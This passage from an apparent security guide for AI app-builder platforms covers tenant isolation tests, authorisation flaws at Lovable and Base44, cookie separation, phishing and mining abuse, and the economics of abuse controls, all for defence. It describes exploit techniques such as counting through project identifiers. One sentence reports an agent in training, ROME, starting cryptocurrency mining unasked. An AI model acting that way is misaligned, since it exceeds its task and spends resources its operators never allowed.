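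The florist's shop could run in a microVM while she builds it and in an isolate once she publishes it, which is close to Cloudflare's basic design. Before she publishes, the platform should check whether all the shop's packages run in an isolate, and choose the isolate only if they do.

### Testing the separation

For these tests, the reviewer uses two test tenants, A and B, and requests that the orchestrator place them on the same host. None of the tests requires a working exploit.

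1. The reviewer compares the kernel version in the sandbox with the host's. If they match, the sandbox may share the host's kernel, as Daytona's does, and the reviewer checks the configuration to find out.
2. The reviewer confirms that the sandbox has no privileged mode and no access to /dev/kvm. They also check the system-call filter on every thread of the engine's process. In arrakis, the main thread had no filter but the 32 others did, so checking one thread can give the wrong answer.
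3. A tries to list B's processes, read B's files and connect to B's development server by its internal address. Every attempt fails.
4. A writes a unique marker everywhere it can, including package and build caches. B can't find the marker. After the platform deletes A's sandbox, the next tenant on that host can't find it either.
5. Two sandboxes start from the same snapshot and each generate a random number and a login token. The results differ.
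6. The platform starts 200 pairs of sandboxes, one free and one paid. No pair shares a host. With random placement on 40 mixed hosts, about five pairs would.
7. The reviewer gets full control of a host that contains only test tenants, then lists every project and secret they can reach. The list contains nothing from any other host.
8. Staff release a harmless update to the host kernel, the guest kernel and the virtual machine monitor. They time how long it takes until no sandbox runs an old version, including those waiting in the pool and those that start from saved snapshots.

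## Checking ownership in the platform's own API and in the browser

A hostile tenant can read the florist's code without escaping from a sandbox if the platform's API doesn't check who owns it. The dashboard, where tenants build and manage their apps, uses that API to open projects, load chats and show logs. The API is part of the control plane and uses credentials that give access to every tenant's data, so if it accepts a request by mistake, the systems behind it probably won't block it. With free sign-up, a missing ownership check ranks first among the example platform's eight threats.

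### A valid request for someone else's project

Before a server returns a project, it must check who is asking (authentication) and whether that person is allowed to access it (authorisation). In broken object-level authorisation, the server checks that the caller is logged in but not that the requested project is theirs.

Suppose a tenant of the example platform owns project 31,406. Their browser sends the first request below when they open their own chat, and they can send the second by changing one digit.

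```
GET /api/projects/31406/chat
GET /api/projects/31407/chat
```

Project 31,407 belongs to the florist. Both requests carry the same valid login, and a server that doesn't check ownership answers both. The API reads the florist's chat from a central database, so her sandbox may not be running at the time. Her microVM, egress rules and credential broker don't protect the chat, even though they all work correctly.

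Common security tools miss the flaw too. *AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) points out that a web application firewall checks for malicious patterns, and this request has none. A scanner that uses one account can't detect that the chat the server returns belongs to someone else. The flaw has been at the top of the API risk list from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, since the list first appeared in 2019.

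Sequential project numbers let an attacker collect every tenant's chats. If each tenant has one project and the API answers ten requests a second, copying all 50,000 chats takes less than an hour and a half. Barach describes a 2025 case at McHire, a recruitment chatbot service. Two researchers logged in to a dormant test account with the password 123456 and found they could retrieve other applicants' chats and contact details by counting down from one applicant number. About 64 million records were accessible, though the vendor disputes the scale and says the researchers viewed only a handful.

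Long random identifiers stop attackers from finding valid ones by counting upward, but they still appear in links, screenshots and page code. So a server can't treat knowing an identifier as proof of ownership, as Base44 found in July 2025.

### How outsiders could join private apps on Base44

Base44 is an app generation platform that the website builder Wix had recently bought. Some companies used it for internal tools and restricted those tools to employees through single sign-on, which lets people sign in with their company login. Wiz found a way to bypass this restriction without a stolen password.

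The researchers started from two public pages of API documentation, which listed one endpoint (an address where an API accepts a particular kind of request) for registering a new user of an app and another for confirming the user's email address. Both endpoints required the app's identifier but not a login. Base44 displayed the identifier in the app's web address and in a public file.

The researchers used a private app's identifier to register with their own email address, then entered the one-time code they received to verify the account. They could then log in through the app's single sign-on page, although the app's owner had never invited them. Wiz confirmed that the bypass worked on several companies' apps, including internal chatbots and HR tools.

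A registration endpoint has to accept people who don't have an account yet, but the server should also have checked whether this particular app accepted new users. Wix added that check within 24 hours of the report on July 9, and Wiz verified it the next day. Wix found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw. Because the fault was in the shared platform, one fix protected every app without any work by customers.

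Wiz also noticed that one of Base44's two "private" settings still let anybody sign up. An owner who chose it could reasonably believe that strangers couldn't get in.

### What "public" meant at Lovable

A similar misunderstanding preceded the exposure of Lovable projects in 2026. Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) explains that the company originally wanted newcomers to learn from one another, so anyone could open a public project, read its code and chat, and remix it. Free projects were public by default, and only paying customers could make theirs private. Many users thought "public" meant only that people could visit the finished app.

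Lovable closed this access in stages. In March 2025 it stopped the API from returning the code and chats of public projects, and by November all new projects were private by default. In February 2026, changes to its backend undid the March protection. From February 3 to April 20, any Lovable user with a link to a public project could potentially read its code and chat.

Starting on February 22, several researchers reported the problem through HackerOne, a company that receives and sorts vulnerability reports for its clients. HackerOne's reviewers closed the reports without passing them to Lovable's security team, because Lovable's notes for reviewers still described public chats as intended behaviour. On April 20 a researcher using the name weezerOSINT published the problem on X. Lovable says it released a fix within two hours.

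Lovable's public explanation took longer to get right. Dharampal-Hornby (2026), in *Lovable denies mass data breach*, reports that the company first wrote "We did not suffer a data breach" and blamed unclear documentation. That evening it conceded that this reply hadn't properly addressed its mistake. According to The Stack, it also admitted to re-enabling access to chats by accident "while unifying permissions in our backend". In a fuller account two days later, Lovable said that source code had also been exposed and called its first response dismissive. The denial makes sense only if a breach requires someone to break in, because the API was giving the data to anyone with an account.

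Lovable and the researcher still describe the scope differently. SQ Magazine reproduces the researcher's post, and The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* gives more detail on the findings.

| Point | Lovable's account | Researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Projects affected | Public projects only | Every project created before November 2025 |
| Data exposed | Chats and source code | Database credentials and customer data as well |
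| What a reader needed | A Lovable account and a link to the project | A free account and as few as five API calls |
| Response to earlier reports | HackerOne closed them without escalating them | Lovable triaged a report from March 3, then protected only new projects |

The accounts of the exposed data do not conflict. Some projects had database credentials in their code, so anyone who could read the code could open the database. The Next Web names a Danish nonprofit, Connected Women in AI, whose exposed records included names, job titles and customer identifiers from a payment service.

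Which projects were affected is harder to establish. The researcher tested two projects by the same developer, and the API denied access to one created in April 2026 but returned all the code of an older one. The researcher concluded that Lovable had fixed only new projects. But new projects had been private by default since November, so the newer project's privacy setting could also explain the result. Many older free projects were public because their owners had no other choice, so "public projects" is a larger group than it sounds. Lovable maintains that private projects were never exposed, and the researcher's published test doesn't show otherwise.

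After the incident, Lovable made all existing public projects, except its official templates, private. On April 22 it was still working out which projects other users had viewed, so it couldn't give the assurance that Wix had given about Base44.

### Keys and customer records in the chat

A chat with a builder agent can reveal more than the finished code. People paste error logs and keys while trying to fix a fault. Halborn, a security company, points out that they may also paste real customer records to show what a database should contain. A founder may describe an entire business plan. The researcher reported finding people's names, email addresses and dates of birth in one Lovable chat.

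The florist might paste her list of 340 customers into the chat and ask for a page that displays it. If she also pastes her payment key and later moves it to the secret store, a copy stays in the chat, where a scan of her source files won't find it.

After an exposure like Lovable's, keys that someone has already copied can still work even once the platform closes access. The platform should search the affected chats for keys, revoke those it controls and tell each tenant exactly which others to replace. A general warning to "rotate your credentials" would mean little to the florist.

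### Who can see a new project

Lovable now has separate settings for project access, which covers the code, chat and unpublished work, and website access, which covers the published app. Changing one doesn't affect the other. By default, only the owner and invited people can see a new project, but anyone with the link can visit the app once the owner publishes it.

Other platforms have made different choices. Replit's *Project Visibility* says that only people and groups the owner invites can see a project, although members of a shared workspace can access projects created there. HeyBoss' *What is the difference between public & private projects?* says that every new project appears by default in a community feed, where other users can view and remix it. An open feed helps beginners learn, as it did at Lovable, but a platform can get most of that benefit from templates and projects that owners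 have deliberately shared.

A private project can still become an exposed app. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with tools from four companies, about 5,000 of which (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data. These include internal tools that their creators may never have meant to publish. Missing database rules can also expose data. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Lovable-Apps* that 7,403 of 34,545 projects connected to the database service Supabase sent visitors records containing email addresses without requiring a login.

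The dashboard should explain what each choice does. "Public" could become "Anyone can visit your shop", and a separate switch, off by default, could read "Other people can copy your code". Sharing the chat should also be a separate choice, because someone copying a shop template rarely needs to see the florist's prompts.

### Why generated pages need their own domain

A correct API check can still fail if a hostile page takes over a tenant's login. Browsers use a page's origin (its protocol, host name and port) to decide which data its scripts can read. If the dashboard and a generated app share an origin, the app's scripts can read data the dashboard has stored in the browser.

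Security Boulevard's *Critical Flaws in Base44 Exposed Sensitive Data and Allowed Account Takeovers* (2025), a republished report from the security company Imperva, describes a Base44 page that displayed users' apps on app.base44.com, the host where people logged in and managed their accounts. The browser kept login tokens in storage that scripts on that host could read, so an attacker could add a script to an app, send another user the link, and steal that user's token. Base44 limited code editing to paying customers, but it enforced this only in the browser, so attackers could get around it.

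When someone logged in to an app built on Base44, the platform passed the app the same token that gave access to the person's main account, so the app's developer could use it to enter that account. Moving the apps elsewhere wouldn't have prevented this. A platform should instead issue each app a separate token that the platform's own API rejects. Imperva reported these flaws in March 2025, and Base44 deployed fixes that month and in April.

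Many sites keep the login in a cookie, a small piece of data that a browser stores and sends back with later requests. The HttpOnly setting stops scripts from reading a cookie. OSV's *CVE-2026-42239* (2026) records that Budibase, an open-source app builder, had left this setting off for its login cookie, so any hostile script on the site could steal a session. Turning HttpOnly on prevents the theft, but a script on the same origin can still send requests while the victim is logged in, and the browser attaches the cookie to them.

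Giving each app its own subdomain separates the origins, but cookies follow looser rules. Suppose the dashboard is at dashboard.example.com and the florist's shop is at florist.example.com. A page on either subdomain can normally set a cookie for all of example.com, and the browser will send it to both. This allows two kinds of interference:

- If the dashboard sets its login cookie for the whole domain, the browser also sends that cookie to every tenant's app. A hostile app with its own server code can copy it from the request.
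- A hostile app can set a cookie with the same name as the dashboard's, containing the attacker's own session. A florist who visits the app could end up working in the attacker's account and put her payment key there.

The platform can avoid both by putting generated pages, including previews, on a different registered domain from its own. For example, Lovable publishes apps under lovable.app by default, while its own site is at lovable.dev.

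This still leaves tenants' apps next to one another under the shared domain. Mozilla's *Public Suffix List* addresses that problem by listing the endings under which different people can register names, such as com and co.uk, which a browser can't work out from the name alone. Browsers that use the list don't let a site set a cookie for everything under a listed ending. *History of the Public Suffix List* (jefftk, 2021) gives the example of github.io, where anyone can publish a page. Since github.io is on the list, browsers treat two users' pages there as separate sites. The hosting company Heroku added herokuapp.com to the list for the same reason, as its *Cookies and the Public Suffix List* explains.

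A platform should add its app domain to the Public Suffix List before it has many tenants, because old browsers and programs may still use outdated copies of the list. Some browsers don't use it at all. The platform should also check that the list covers each level of its app addresses. On Lovable's business plans, an app's address can include the workspace's name before lovable.app. If the list contains only lovable.app, all the apps in that workspace count as one site and can set cookies for one another. That may be acceptable for one company's tools, but it would be risky for a freelancer with 30 clients.

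The platform can give the dashboard's login cookie a name that begins with `__Host-`. Browsers that support this prefix accept such a cookie only for the exact host that set it, so a page on another subdomain can't replace it. Even with this extra protection, the dashboard and the apps should have separate domains. The Public Suffix List doesn't prevent fraud on a tenant's own page.

### Enforcing authorisation in one place

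On many servers, developers have to remember to add an ownership check to each endpoint. Sending every request through one authorisation service is safer. The service receives the caller's identity, the action and the requested object, and refuses any request that no rule allows. The code behind an endpoint should be unable to load a project until the service has approved the request.

The service has to trace every object back to its project. Chats, log files, snapshots and deployments often have their own identifiers. If the server checks that the caller owns project 31,406 but then loads whatever log number the request contains, the caller can read the florist's log by sending its number with their own project number.

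A database rule can provide a second check. The API can handle ordinary requests through a login that the rule limits to the current tenant's rows, and use the administration key only for jobs that need it. A mistake in the authorisation service would then often produce an empty result instead of somebody else's project.

Central enforcement also means that one mistake can affect many endpoints. Lovable says its regression happened while it was unifying permissions, which is the kind of work that central enforcement requires. Before moving its checks into one service, a platform should record what every endpoint allows and refuses, then compare that record with the endpoints' behavior after the change.

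### A test matrix with two tenants

The reviewer creates tenant A, who owns a test copy of the florist's shop, and tenant B, who owns an unrelated project. They also create an end user with an account in A's shop, and use a logged-out browser to act as an anonymous visitor. The table shows how the platform's API should respond when each one requests A's private project.

| Caller | Project code and settings | Chat | Secrets | Logs |
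|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, tenant A | Read and change | Read and delete | Replace, but not read back | Read |
| Other tenant, B | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| End user of A's shop | Login required | Login required | Login required | Login required |
| Anonymous visitor | Login required | Login required | Login required | Login required |

The end user gets the same answer as the anonymous visitor because a shop login should grant no permissions on the platform. Tenant B gets "not found" instead of "forbidden" because, as Barach explains, different replies for real and invented identifiers let an attacker discover which projects exist.

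Publishing the shop changes none of these cells, since visitors use the shop's own address. If A lets others remix the project, B may copy the code, but the other 15 cells stay the same. Lovable's regression would have failed this test in the cell for B and the chat.

Barach's scanner automates part of the work. It lists the records that each test account owns, fetches them as their owner, then requests them again from the other account. It reports a leak only if the reply contains the requested record's identifier, because some servers return an error message with a success code. On a deliberately faulty service with three records per account, it found all six forbidden reads and showed that an attacker could reach records by counting through their identifiers. It reported nothing on a corrected version. Barach built both services, so the result shows that the method works but not how often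 it would find flaws on a real platform.

The scanner reads the API's published description and tests only whether callers can read records. It would probably have missed Base44's flaw, which involved creating an account. A platform therefore needs broader tests:

1. The build system takes the list of endpoints from the server's own code and blocks the release if any endpoint has no expected result for each of the four callers.
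2. The owner's request has to succeed before the other callers try it. Otherwise a broken endpoint that refuses everyone would appear secure.
3. Tenant B tries to read, change and delete A's objects, and also sends requests that combine B's project number with the identifiers of A's chats and logs.
4. The anonymous visitor tries to register for an app that accepts only invited users.
5. The tests cover projects created before and after each major permission change. A new test project alone could have hidden the fault the researcher found in an older Lovable project.
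6. A page in B's published app tries to read the dashboard's stored data and set a cookie for the shared app domain. Both attempts fail.

These tests are quick enough to run at every release. If the example platform has 120 endpoints, four callers, three visibility settings and projects of two ages, testing each combination once takes 2,880 requests. At 20 requests a second, that is less than two and a half minutes. Separate tests for changes and deletions add to this, but the total should still be only minutes. The platform should also run the matrix against its live service every hour, using only test tenants, because a configuration change can alter permissions without a release.

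### Keeping the triage notes current

Release tests will miss some faults, so platforms still need a reliable way to get outside reports to the right people. At Lovable, the first report came 19 days after the exposure began. If HackerOne had escalated it and Lovable had fixed the fault that day, the exposure would have been 57 days shorter.

Lovable has since said that any product change affecting access to user data will automatically trigger an update to its triage notes. A platform can go further and generate the notes from the same matrix that its tests use. When someone reports that one tenant can read another's chat, the reviewer can find that cell, see that the expected response is "not found" and know that the report describes a fault. An engineer who changes the cell also changes the test and the notes.

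The matrix may be wrong, so outside reviewers shouldn't close a report about access to another tenant's data until a member of the platform's security team has tried to reproduce it with the two test tenants. Reviewers should close a duplicate only if the original report is still open or they have confirmed that the fix works for both old and new projects.

The platform can test this process by adding a harmless security hole to a staging server (a private copy of the service) and having a colleague report it through the public form. Staff record how long the report takes to reach someone who can fix the code. If a reviewer closes the report as intended behaviour, staff find out which note was wrong.

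## Limiting abuse of compute, addresses and domains

Even when every ownership check works, an ordinary account gives an abuser five things that are worth money elsewhere.

| What the account provides | What an abuser does with it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Mines cryptocurrency | The platform, and tenants whose apps slow down |
| Model tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for | Resells access to the model | The platform |
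| A network address with a clean record | Sends spam or scans other networks | Tenants who share the address |
| An address under a trusted domain | Hosts fake login pages | The victims, and tenants who share the domain |
| Bandwidth | Floods a server with traffic | The target and the platform |

### Mining on free accounts

A cryptocurrency miner repeats a calculation and occasionally earns new coins from the currency's network. Coins mined on a rented processor are usually worth much less than the rent, so mining this way is profitable only if someone else pays the rent.

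Build services faced compute abuse before app generation platforms did. They run each customer's code in a fresh virtual machine to compile and test it, much as a sandbox does. The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* describes how gangs in 2021 opened free accounts at GitHub, GitLab, Microsoft Azure and the web host Render, mined cryptocurrency until the credits ran out, and then opened more accounts. The mining left honest users of Sourcehut, a small provider, waiting in long queues for their builds.

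GitLab began asking new free users for a payment card, which it checked with a one-dollar transaction. Sourcehut and TravisCI planned to end their free service. Charging doesn't always keep miners out, though. An engineer at CodeShip told The Record that some gangs mined at full capacity after paying the company's small fees, which were far less than it would cost to rent from Amazon directly.

A larger campaign, PURPLEURCHIN, followed in 2022. Morin (2022) reports in *The discovery of a massive cryptomining operation leveraging GitHub Actions* that the group automated its work at several levels and regularly rotated its accounts. According to The CyberWire's *An analysis of the PurpleUrchin campaign*, the group opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute at its peak, using stolen or false card details. Computer Weekly's *Cyber gang abused free trials to exploit public cloud CPU resources*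 puts the total at more than 130,000 fake accounts, which would take 18 to 30 days to open at the peak rate.

Estimates of what this cost the providers vary widely. Protos' *Stealthy crypto miners loot altcoins with GitHub trial accounts* puts the cost at about $15 a month for each free GitHub account, and more than $100,000 for each monero coin the group mined. A monero was worth roughly $150 at the time, so the providers would have lost over $600 for every dollar the group made. Clark (2023), in *Google’s Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked*, gives a loss of $53 per dollar for the same campaign. Both estimates come from Sysdig, the security company that discovered the campaign. Even by the lower estimate, a group that makes little money can cause providers large losses.

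Clark also describes miners who got free access to Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running AI models, through online courses at Coursera. Each fake account started dozens of machines, and each machine probably earned only a dollar or two before the trial ended. The miners wanted graphics processors, which mine about six times as fast as comparable ordinary processors. Sysdig has seen such groups use disposable email addresses, phone numbers and payment cards, and automatically solve CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to tell people from programs.

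The Hacker News (2026) reported in October 2026 that mining malware called PoeLLM had infected more than 3,400 servers by targeting AI systems that their owners had left exposed to the internet. This is the newest large case, and it didn't depend on free accounts. A public preview can be exposed in the same way, so a miner found in the florist's sandbox may belong to an intruder. An agent may also have started it. Researchers at Alibaba reported that ROME, an agent they were training, began mining cryptocurrency without being asked. The platform should therefore stop the program first and decide afterwards whether the tenant did anything wrong.

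### Reselling access to the model

Many platforms offer model use below cost, through a free allowance or a fixed monthly price. This works as long as most people use little. An abuser can set up a proxy that sends other people's requests through the builder agent to the model and returns the answers. The platform then pays for strangers to use the model for any purpose.

Customers who don't think they are abusing anything can cause the same strain. In February 2026 Google cut off some users of Antigravity, its coding platform. VentureBeat reports that they had connected it to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to get more tokens from Google's Gemini models. Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind wrote that "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for other customers, and that Google needed a quick way to stop that usage.

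Some of those users were paying $250 a month. Mohan acknowledged that some hadn't known they were breaking the terms, and promised them a way to regain access. Several people also said they had lost their whole Google accounts, though Google DeepMind told VentureBeat that it had cut access only to Antigravity. In response, OpenClaw's creator announced that OpenClaw would drop support for Google.

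A firm token limit, after which the tool stops or starts charging the full price, would have protected the other customers without requiring Google to judge anyone's motives. On the example platform, the harness can count each tenant's tokens and refuse requests that don't come from one of its own building sessions. It can also detect accounts that use many tokens but hardly change a file. A few of those will be honest tenants planning a large project, so the platform should first lower their limit and explain why.

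Published apps can offer a second way to the model. If the florist's shop has an assistant that answers questions about flowers, and the platform pays for it, a stranger can send it unrelated work. Each app needs its own token limit, and so does each visitor. (Theft of the platform's own model key is a different problem, because the thief doesn't need an account.)

### Phishing pages on a trusted domain

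A phishing page imitates a company's site to collect passwords or card numbers. App generation platforms make such pages easy to build and also host them. In Unit 42's 2025 data, website generators accounted for about 4% of AI service use but 40% of the services that attackers misused for phishing. One popular builder published sites without checking an email address or phone number.

Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* gives the most detailed account of a single platform. From February 2025, Proofpoint detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable addresses in email each month. One campaign that February sent hundreds of thousands of messages to more than 5,000 organisations. Its links opened a page on lovable.app with a simple arithmetic CAPTCHA, and anyone who solved it went on to a fake Microsoft login. The fake login passed the password and one-time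 code to Microsoft as the victim entered them, and kept the session cookie Microsoft returned.

In June 2025 a smaller campaign of about 3,500 messages imitated the delivery company UPS. Its phishing page collected card details and sent them to a Telegram channel. The page's creator had used a free Lovable account, so anyone on Lovable could remix the page, using a prompt to change the brand and where the card details went. When Proofpoint's researchers tried Lovable themselves, one or two prompts produced a working phishing site, and Lovable added deceptive wording of its own.

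Lovable removed one group of hundreds of phishing domains within a week. It told Proofpoint that in July 2025 it added checks on prompts as users type them and a daily scan of published projects.

Attackers used v0, Vercel's app builder, in much the same way. Bordjiba and De la Hoz (2025), in *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites*, found copies of several companies' sign-in pages, including one belonging to a customer of Okta, which makes login software. The attackers also hosted the stolen logos on Vercel. If the fake pages had loaded the logos from the real companies' servers, those companies could have noticed the requests in their logs. Vercel restricted access to the pages, but open-source copies of v0 are available, so an attacker refused by v0 can still generate a page elsewhere and look for somewhere to host it. A host that checks only the prompts given to its own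 builder would miss that page.

Abuse counts by host don't show which platform has the worst problem. Trend Micro found 52 fake CAPTCHA sites on Vercel, 43 on Lovable and 3 on Netlify in 2025. A year later, a much larger Kaspersky count, published in Securelist's *Phishers are hijacking legitimate cloud infrastructure*, put vercel.app's share of phishing at 13.8% and netlify.app's at 10.0%, a much smaller gap. The two companies measured different kinds of page, and neither adjusted for the number of legitimate sites on each platform.

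The growth in abuse is easier to establish. According to Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut*, abuse reports at one platform rose from fewer than 250 a month in January 2025 to more than 4,000 that October. Attacks at another rose from about ten a month to more than 1,500 in March 2026. The platforms were also growing fast, which must explain some of the increase, but probably not all of a sixteenfold rise in nine months.

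Attackers also move between platforms. *Corporate phishing technique uses popular AI web development platform* (Davison, 2026) describes abuse of Tencent's EdgeOne Pages after similar attacks that used Bubble, another app builder. In April 2026 Trend Micro found a phishing attack that relied on the file storage and sharing features of Kuse, a free AI app. Platforms therefore have to check shared files as well as published pages.

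In late 2026 the security company Aikido found 42 phishing pages imitating 28 brands on Hugging Face (Ahmed, 2026, *Hackers used Hugging Face's AI site builder to create fake Microsoft login*). Hugging Face's site builder, DeepSite, had generated 29 of them. *Reputation Radar #22* (2026) adds that the attackers' prompts asked DeepSite to hide the pages from search engines and from common tools that fetch pages automatically. Few honest customers want that, and only the platform sees the prompt. Aikido reported the pages on October 16, and all of them were offline by October 29.

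### Why filters trust a new platform's domain

Email filters and browsers assess a link partly by its domain's reputation. An attacker's newly registered domain has no reputation, which many filters treat as mildly suspicious. But a new page under lovable.app or vercel.app starts with the reputation of the whole platform, where most apps are legitimate.

Filters score a domain on its past behavior, so a young platform can become popular enough to look safe before enough people have reported abuse on it. IRONSCALES, an email security company, calls this reputation lag. In the case it describes, a fake login page on lovable.app passed URL checks. The email carrying the link also passed standard sender authentication, because the attacker had set up a domain properly and sent the message through Amazon.

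Once reports arrive, a filter can block either the reported page or its whole domain, and both options have drawbacks. Blocking one page does little, since attackers rarely reuse it. Cofense (2026) found that 76% of the links in the phishing attacks it analysed had appeared in no other campaign among its customers. Blocking the whole domain also stops later phishing pages there, but it blocks legitimate sites too. Recorded Future (2026) advises companies to weigh blocking, flagging and allowing for each such hosting service. The company behind *Reputation Radar #22* flags Hugging Face pages as "investigate".

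A platform can publish free apps under one registered domain and paid apps under another, so that paying tenants stay online if filters block the free domain. Honest free tenants would still share a domain with scammers, so the platform should also remove abusive pages quickly.

### Attacks from shared addresses

Sandboxes usually share a few public network addresses for outgoing traffic. A server that receives spam from one sandbox sees only the shared address and reports it to a blocklist, a public register of misused addresses. Mail servers and firewalls that consult the blocklist may then refuse traffic from every sandbox that shares the address.

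Suppose the example platform's 2,000 running sandboxes share ten addresses, 200 to each. If one spammer gets an address blocked, the other 199 tenants on it are affected. About 40 of them are paying customers if free and paying tenants are mixed as before. The florist's order confirmations may go undelivered, or her courier's server may reject her bookings, and she won't find the cause in her project. The platform can protect paying tenants by giving the 1,600 free sandboxes eight of the addresses and the 400 paid ones the other two. An address can take weeks to lose a bad reputation, so the platform should keep a few spares.

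Addresses that host pages have the same weakness. Although most phishing links in Cofense's data were new, 94% of them led to network addresses that its analysts had seen more than once. Defenders therefore have good reason to block the address, but on a platform, thousands of legitimate apps may share it.

An attacker could use sandboxes to scan many addresses for servers with known weaknesses, or to flood a server with more traffic than it can handle. The egress rules that keep stolen data in the sandbox also prevent most scanning and flooding, because code that can reach only approved destinations can't contact a random server. A flood aimed at an approved destination would still get through, so each sandbox also needs a limit on traffic and on new connections. If an attacker has 100 free sandboxes and each can send a gigabit a second, the total is 100 gigabits a second, enough to overwhelm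 most small hosting companies. Limiting each sandbox to 10 megabits a second reduces the total to one gigabit a second. Cloudflare (2026) warns that cheap, high-bandwidth cloud services now let unskilled attackers carry out attacks that once took more skill.

Blocking port 25, which carries messages between mail servers, stops a sandbox from delivering spam directly. The florist doesn't need the port for her shop, since she can send confirmations through an email company's API. The block protects the platform's addresses but does little for its domain. In the campaigns Proofpoint traced, the attackers sent their messages through other companies, such as SendGrid and Zoho, and used Lovable only for the page behind the link.

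### When abuse stops paying

An abuser's gain from one account is

gain = r × h − a

where r is the revenue per hour, h is the number of hours before the platform shuts the account down, and a is the cost of opening it. All the figures below are invented.

A miner who earns $0.002 an hour for 20 hours on one account makes $0.04. The account costs one cent, mostly for a disposable email address and a solved CAPTCHA, which leaves a profit of three cents. If the processor time costs the platform $0.10 an hour, the platform loses $2. With 1,000 accounts, the miner makes $30 and the platform loses $2,000.

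A miner breaks even after running an account for five hours. If the platform shuts accounts down after four, the miner takes in $0.008 per account, for a net loss of $0.002. The platform still loses $0.40 per account, so it saves money mainly because the miner moves elsewhere.

The same controls work differently against token resale. Suppose each new account gets a single allowance of model use worth 50 cents, which a reseller can sell for ten cents. The reseller's profit is nine cents, three times as much as from mining. Faster shutdown hardly helps, because the reseller can use up the allowance within minutes. A smaller allowance would work, as would a sign-up check that added more than nine cents to the cost of an account.

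Phishing is much harder to make unprofitable than mining. Say a phishing page brings in $5 an hour and a stricter sign-up check has raised the cost of an account to $1. A miner would need 500 hours to break even, but the phisher needs 12 minutes. Netcraft gives its median takedown time as 33 minutes, and a page that lasts that long earns $2.75, for a profit of $1.75. A card check that ends mining may therefore barely reduce phishing, and the platform has to find most phishing pages before anyone visits them.

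The formula also leaves out abusers who don't care whether an account makes money. Someone who wants to flood a rival's shop will pay for accounts that never earn anything.

### Which term each control changes

| Control | Effect on the abuser | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Card or phone check at sign-up | Raises a | Stolen and prepaid cards pass |
| Processor quota | Lowers r for mining | Slows honest builds |
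| Spending cap on tokens and traffic | Limits r × h | Each new account brings a new cap |
| Detection of mining patterns | Shortens h | A miner can run at half speed |
| Blocked ports | Lowers r for spam and scanning | Does nothing about traffic on ordinary web ports |
| Separate address pools and domains | Almost none, but limits the harm to other tenants | Honest free tenants stay exposed |
| Page check before publication | Cuts h to zero for the pages it catches | The attacker can edit the page later |
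| Faster takedown | Shortens h | The attacker can publish again from another account |

Sign-up checks vary widely. Netcraft found that some platforms ask only for an email address, and that most accept free webmail accounts even if they reject the best-known disposable ones. Fraudsters also buy prepaid cards in shops to pay for subscriptions. *Steal Smarter, Not Harder* (DeHarty, 2026) lists Vercel's professional tier at $20 a month, a small expense for a phishing campaign. A platform can let people try the builder without a card and ask for more proof only when a user requests something abusers value, such as a public address or a long-running process.

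A quota on each account works only if attackers can't easily open more accounts. In a campaign found by the security company JFrog, attackers advertised game cheats that installed password-stealing software. *Reputation Radar #22* reports 3,501 malicious pages on about 175 Hugging Face accounts, or about 20 per account, and 1,559 code repositories on 1,557 GitHub accounts. A limit of five pages per account would have forced the attackers to open at least 701 Hugging Face accounts. The same limit on repositories would have made no difference on GitHub, where they already used a separate account for nearly every repository.

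The platform therefore has to link accounts that belong to one person. These accounts may share a payment card, a template, a mining wallet or the address that receives stolen passwords. When staff remove a phishing page, they should search every project for remixes of its code and for pages that send passwords to the same address, because otherwise, as DeHarty notes, the attacker redeploys.

To detect mining, the platform can look for a processor that stays busy for hours while nobody edits the project, since a build usually finishes within minutes. A list of known mining servers helps less, because the Vertex AI miners connected to their own server through port 80, which ordinary web traffic also uses. Quotas are harder to evade. A limit like Lovable's, which allows a short burst of speed and then very little, provides enough compute for a build but too little for mining to be worthwhile.

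Platforms should check each page's source, its server code and the prompts that produced it, because an outside scanner that reaches a CAPTCHA can't read the page behind it, as Trend Micro points out. Signs of phishing include a well-known company's logo next to a password field, a form that sends its contents to a Telegram channel, and code that shows automated visitors a different page. Prompt filters are less dependable than these checks. Netcraft's researchers generated working copies of a postal service's page and a streaming service's page with little difficulty, though they never published them.

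The check should also follow links and redirects to their final destination. In the cases that *Reputation Radar #22* describes, the chain began on a well-known site and ended on a previously unseen domain. The check should run again after every edit and on a schedule, because the attacker can change where a redirect leads without editing the page on the platform.

### What a false alarm costs

Detectors make mistakes, and legitimate apps greatly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose 50 of the example platform's 50,000 published apps are phishing pages, and a daily scan catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate apps. The scan flags 45 phishing pages and about 250 legitimate apps, so about 85% of the apps it flags are legitimate. If the platform deleted every flagged app automatically, the florist could lose her shop in the week of Valentine's Day because her login page resembled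 her payment company's.

Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.05% reduces the honest apps to about 25, but a stricter detector will usually miss more phishing. The platform can avoid part of this trade by making the first response mild and easy to reverse:

- A sandbox that looks like a miner drops to a fraction of a core. An honest tenant gets a slow build, while the miner loses nearly all their revenue.
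- A suspicious page from an account opened an hour ago goes offline until a person has looked at it. Few honest visitors will miss it.
- A suspicious page from a shop with months of real orders stays up, but its password and card fields stop working until someone reviews it, ideally within the hour.
- An account that reaches its token limit gets a message with the price of continuing.

Each suspension should affect only the misused service. If the florist's chat shows odd token use, her shop should stay online and she should still be able to download her code. The notice should explain what happened in words she understands and give her a way to reach a person.

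Sign-up checks also turn away legitimate users, usually without the platform noticing. A student without a payment card, for example, leaves before building anything. In 2021, lone developers lost free build services because cryptocurrency miners had abused them. The platform can estimate how many legitimate users the card check turns away by dropping it for a random 1% of new visitors, with tight quotas, and comparing how many visitors in each group go on to build a real app.

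### Measuring a and h

The reviewer should measure the terms of the formula rather than guess them. They need a few test accounts, a server of their own, and an invented company with its own logo and login page. They add this company to the list of brands the page check protects. The abuse team shouldn't know when the tests will run.

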